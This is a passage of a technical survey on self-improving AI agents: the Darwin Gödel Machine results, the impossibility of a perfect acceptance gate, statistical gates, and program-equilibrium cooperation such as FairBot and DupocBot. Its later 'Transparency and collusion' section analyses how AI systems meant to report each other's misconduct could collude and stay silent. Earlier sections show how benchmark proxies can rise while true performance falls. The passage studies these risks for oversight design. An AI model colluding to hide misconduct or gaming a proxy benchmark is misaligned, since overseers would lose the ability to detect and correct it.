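After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. They also carried over to other tests, and the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues gave that agent a newer language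 model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model.

In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications and progress soon slowed, so the agents' changes to themselves seem to have made them better at making further changes. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change held back the agents that came after it. The archive reduces the need for trust, because no successor permanently replaces its parent. The best agent's ancestors included two whose scores had dropped.

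The system also never lets a successor change the test, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. As with Amin's fixed proof checker, the people in charge have to trust only the parts that stay the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that let an agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is more relevant to whether a parent can trust a successor than the successor's own score, because an agent can score well and still produce poor successors.

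Good benchmark results justify trusting an agent only in what the benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at modifying itself, which is plausible because both involve editing code. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting problems worse with each generation. They ran every agent in an isolated environment and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

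### What an automatic gate can guarantee

A gate is a program that decides whether to adopt a proposed change. Ideally, it would never accept a change that isn't an improvement and never reject one that is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no gate that always halts can avoid both errors for every possible change. The counterexample is a program that runs the gate on its own code and misbehaves exactly when the gate accepts it, so either decision is wrong.

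Randomising the gate doesn't help, although randomness lets the reflective oracle avoid contradiction. If a randomised gate were right with probability at least two thirds on every change, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and adopt the more likely decision. That program would be the deterministic gate already shown to be impossible. Keeping the gate secret makes the contrary program harder to construct, but the program still exists.

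A gate can easily meet just one of the requirements, for example by rejecting every change so that it accepts no bad ones. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is more useful, and it also accepts no bad changes if its logic is sound. But it rejects infinitely many good ones, because proving that a change is an improvement may require proving that the old program never succeeds. That is a Π₁ claim, and no sound proof system can prove every true claim of that kind.

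Limiting the running time and the number of proposals removes the contradiction. A gate can run each candidate for, say, an hour and compare their scores. A candidate that tries to run the whole gate inside itself won't finish within the hour. The gate is then never wrong about which candidate does better within an hour, but that score is only a proxy for what its users want.

The proxy can rise while real performance falls. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives an example in which every update makes a program faster at one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. The table shows five such updates on ten tasks.

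| Updates so far | Solved in time (benchmark score) | Solved, but too slowly | Never solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update, and after five updates the program can solve only half the problems it originally could. This happens even though no program attempts to deceive the gate or refers to itself. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how quickly the scores could diverge if the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

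The impossibility proof doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't just a program. Human judgment could therefore help, but people might still misjudge the contrary program.

### Does a system need to understand itself to keep improving?

Some researchers suspect that testing will stop producing improvements unless a system also understands how it works. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conjecture that self-improvement stalls or reverses below a certain threshold of introspection, and that above it a system can keep improving without outside help. They use "introspection" to mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and find what to change, which is more than having correct beliefs about its present beliefs.

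Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some programs can simulate themselves for a limited number of steps. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that language models do so, or that the threshold exists. The experiments it reviews had mixed results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some private access to itself. In another, 21 models showed no such advantage when reporting their own judgments about language. The paper concludes that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

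This evidence supports caution about relying on a model's own account of a proposed change, but it doesn't show that fuller introspection is necessary. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores even though its language model couldn't inspect or change its own parameters. However, it relied on an external benchmark throughout.

### How small errors add up

Yudkowsky argued for proof because small risks accumulate when an agent modifies itself many times. If each change independently has probability p of being disastrous, the chance of at least one disaster in n changes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

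| Risk per change | 100 changes | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep the total risk at 1% over 10,000 changes, an agent must keep the risk of each change to about one in a million. Tests can hardly establish this. Even if a new version passed every test, the agent would need about three million independent tests to be 95% confident that the version fails less than once in a million cases, and it would have to repeat this for every change.

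The more ordinary error of accepting a change that lowers average performance is much easier to limit. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) sets a limit on the chance of ever making this error and divides it among all future changes. With a total limit of 5%, for example, the nth change could get 5% divided by n(n + 1). The first would get 2.5%, the tenth about 0.05% and the hundredth about 0.0005%, and the sum would never exceed 5%. The amount of testing needed to confirm an improvement of a given size grows only slowly as the permitted chance of error shrinks, so the hundredth change would need a little over three times as many test tasks as the first. Because the test is so strict, it misses some real improvements.

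Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often gates make such mistakes. They let language-model agents revise their own prompts, tools and other supporting software on three benchmarks. When a simple gate accepted any change with a higher test score, 45.59% of the changes it accepted made the agent worse. Chance results on a limited set of tasks can look like progress, especially when the gate keeps reusing the same tasks.

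Their own gate reduced this share to 2.78%, and the agents still improved by an average of 24.84 percentage points. The gate treats evidence for a change as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, task by task, that the change is acceptable. The bets are set up so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the change is unacceptable. If the permitted error is 1%, the gate accepts the change only when the winnings reach 100 dollars, which happens at most 1% of the time for an unacceptable change.

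However, Gao and colleagues limit the expected share of bad changes among those the gate accepts, not the chance of ever accepting one. With a limit of 5%, an agent that accepts 1,000 changes could expect up to 50 bad ones. The guarantee also assumes that reusing test tasks inflates the scores by no more than a fixed amount, and it covers only what the tasks measure. It therefore allows the drift in the ten-task example, and the gate would accept a change that is better on average but disastrous once in a million cases.

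The calculation in the table assumes that the risk per change stays the same. If each successor is twice as good at checking changes as its parent, a risk that starts at 1% falls to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total stays below 2% however many changes follow. An agent could then reasonably trust a long line of successors without proof. But the successors' ability to check changes would have to improve faster than the changes became harder to check. A successor that has accepted one bad change may also have lost some of the judgment it needs to notice the next.

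## Cooperation that depends on self-reference

Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from approving an exact copy of itself as its successor. In another setting, it helps by letting two agents cooperate even though each will cooperate only after proving that the other will.

The setting is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, the first player's listed first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
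|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always gets 1 more by defecting, so in classical game theory both players defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit programs, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. A program can then make its cooperation depend on what the other program will do.

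### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, meaning that FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

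Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. But they do cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.
2. □A → B. The same holds for the second FairBot.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
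4. □(A and B) → (A and B). From lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B. By Löb's theorem, from line 4.

An agent judging its successor also needed a statement like line 4, "if this is provable, then it is true", but couldn't establish it for acts in general. Unlike a proof that a bridge is safe, which has no effect on the bridge, a proof that two FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate. Line 4 can therefore be proved for them in Peano arithmetic from their code alone.

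The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use theories that contradict each other. One FairBot might use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. Both can prove everything that Peano arithmetic proves, which is enough for them to cooperate.

FairBot can't get 3 instead of 2 by defecting once it has found its proof, because a program that defected at that point would have different code, and its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates.

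FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it would score higher by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. It has to look for the extra proof in a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is needed because FairBot defects against a defector only when it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that there is no such proof without proving its own consistency.

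### Why a limited search is enough

FairBot's search has no limit, so no real program could carry it out. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Later papers call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what it does against itself, and none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

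Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters". The bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a limit f(k) that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose a theory proves, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is some threshold such that the theory proves p(k) for all k above it.

Let p(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be k. The condition holds because if p(k) has a proof within the limit, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. So p(k) is true for all k above some threshold.

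A proof of cooperation can use a diagonal sentence, as the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem does, to avoid an endless series in which the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on. The argument is the same for every large k, so the theory can prove it once and then fill in the number. Writing out a number takes few characters, about ten for a billion and thirteen for a trillion, so the proof hardly gets longer as k grows. The search limit grows in step with k and eventually exceeds the length of the proof. If the general argument took a million characters, for instance, a limit of a billion would be ample.

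Nobody knows the actual threshold, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. If the limit is too low, both programs run out of proofs to check, so they defect.

### Cooperating by default

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects against another CupodBot when both have large enough limits, even though it looks friendlier than DupocBot. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so the bounded theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

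The outcome therefore depends on what the programs search for, even if they are equally transparent and equally good at finding proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) concludes that organisations about to reveal how they make decisions should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they are sure the other side will, rather than a policy of defecting once they are sure it won't.

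### A machine-checked version

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved results like these in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Lean checks the proofs no matter who wrote them, but people still have to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

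About 96,000 of the lines deal with one step in the bounded theorem, the counterpart of internal necessitation. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a theory can verify a proof of n characters with another proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their theory, in which the length of the second proof is bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough because the argument uses the step only for proofs that are very short compared with k. But the weaker bound guarantees nothing for realistic limits. The sixteenth power of the number of binary digits in k is smaller than k only when k is above 10³², though the real threshold may be far lower.

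The team studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs counting each program paired with itself, and determined the outcome for 69 of those pairs. One of these results proves a conjecture by Critch and colleagues that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The theory in the Lean proof treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

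The work also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They had stated that the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, but with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone. A proof of that sentence would make the program defect, which would make the sentence true because its condition is false. By the bounded theorem, the program finds such a proof. In the same way, a spurious proof made the agent take the five-dollar bill.

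In the other nine pairs, one program has to prove that another's search fails. For example, DupocBot may face a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. This program cooperates with DupocBot because it finds no such proof. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open question about how long a proof a theory needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction.

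### Transparency and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues also tested eight programs that had only partial information about their opponents. Each program received the probability that its opponent was each of the possible programs. It cooperated if the probabilities of those it would normally cooperate with added up to at least a set threshold. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

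When programs needed to be 80% sure, and the information reflected how their opponents behaved, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure could cooperate fully at 14% transparency, while those that had to be certain needed full transparency.

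Cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to report each other's misconduct. If two systems would both benefit from keeping quiet, but each is tempted to report the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means colluding. The experiments suggest that overseers should limit what such systems can learn about one another. However, the experiments involved only eight simple programs, and the sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the unsettled pairs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but it does not begin at a single point.

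### What levels would do to cooperation

Suppose we stratified these programs by giving each one a level and letting it prove things only about programs at lower levels. This would block the circular argument, because two FairBots could never both reason about each other. The table shows what would happen in several pairings.

| First program | Second program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator, level 0 | FairBot, level 1 | both cooperate |
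| FairBot, level 1 | FairBot, level 1 | both defect |
| FairBot, level 1 | FairBot, level 2 | both defect |
| CupodBot, level 1 | CupodBot, level 1 | both cooperate |
| CupodBot, level 1 | FairBot, level 2 | both cooperate |
| CupodBot, level 1 | Unconditional defector, level 2 | only CupodBot cooperates |

In every pair of stratified programs that act only on proofs, at least one can't prove anything about the other and falls back on its default. If that default is to defect, the two can't both cooperate. If it is to cooperate, the program will also cooperate with any defector at its opponent's level. So whenever two such programs cooperate, a defector could exploit at least one of them. Two ordinary FairBots can cooperate without being exploitable in this way.

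Levels can still be useful in a smaller role. Barasz and colleagues give their programs ranks, which they compare to Bertrand Russell's theory of types. A program may reason about how any opponent would treat it, but may consider how that opponent would treat a third program only if the third program has a lower rank. PrudentBot uses this permission to check how its opponent would treat an unconditional defector. The authors prove that a program in their framework that ignores third parties can cooperate with FairBot only if it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

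### Exact copies and simulations

CliqueBot avoids Löb's theorem by cooperating only with programs whose code is identical to its own. It still needs self-reference, because it has to know its own code, but comparing two texts requires no proofs. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and nobody can exploit them. But if someone adds a comment to one of them or rewrites it in another programming language, both defect. One could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

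Another approach is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. If both programs always did this, the simulations would never end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating anything, and every program above it copies that choice, so the two programs always cooperate. If ε is 10%, the chain of nested programs is ten runs long on average.

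This program has the drawback of cooperating with a defector 10% of the time, but the defector earns only 1.2 on average, while cooperating would earn it 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and DupocBot also cooperate with each other, which gives designers some assurance that they needn't all choose the same method.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why simulation is harder with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so if ε is 10%, each run starts 1.8 more on average, and the process may never end. Its solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Without a shared sequence, simulation can't achieve every equilibrium that exact-copy programs can.

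### Can programs really read each other?

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial, because programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long calculations. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, so DupocBot can't try them all. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But someone has to supply a proof that fits both programs, which gets harder the more their designs differ.

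A more serious problem is that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network, even with its full code. Cooper and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer simulation, which only requires running the network. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot rewards opponents that are easy to analyse, which gives designers a reason to build such agents.

The programs don't need to be certain of each other's actions. A variant of DupocBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. If q is 95%, two of these programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time. This still requires a proof about the opponent, so it doesn't help with a network that nobody can analyse.

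An AI system that is hard to analyse could write a simple program to play for it. The other player can examine the program instead of the AI system, but needs some assurance that the program will make the decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs and found that some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.
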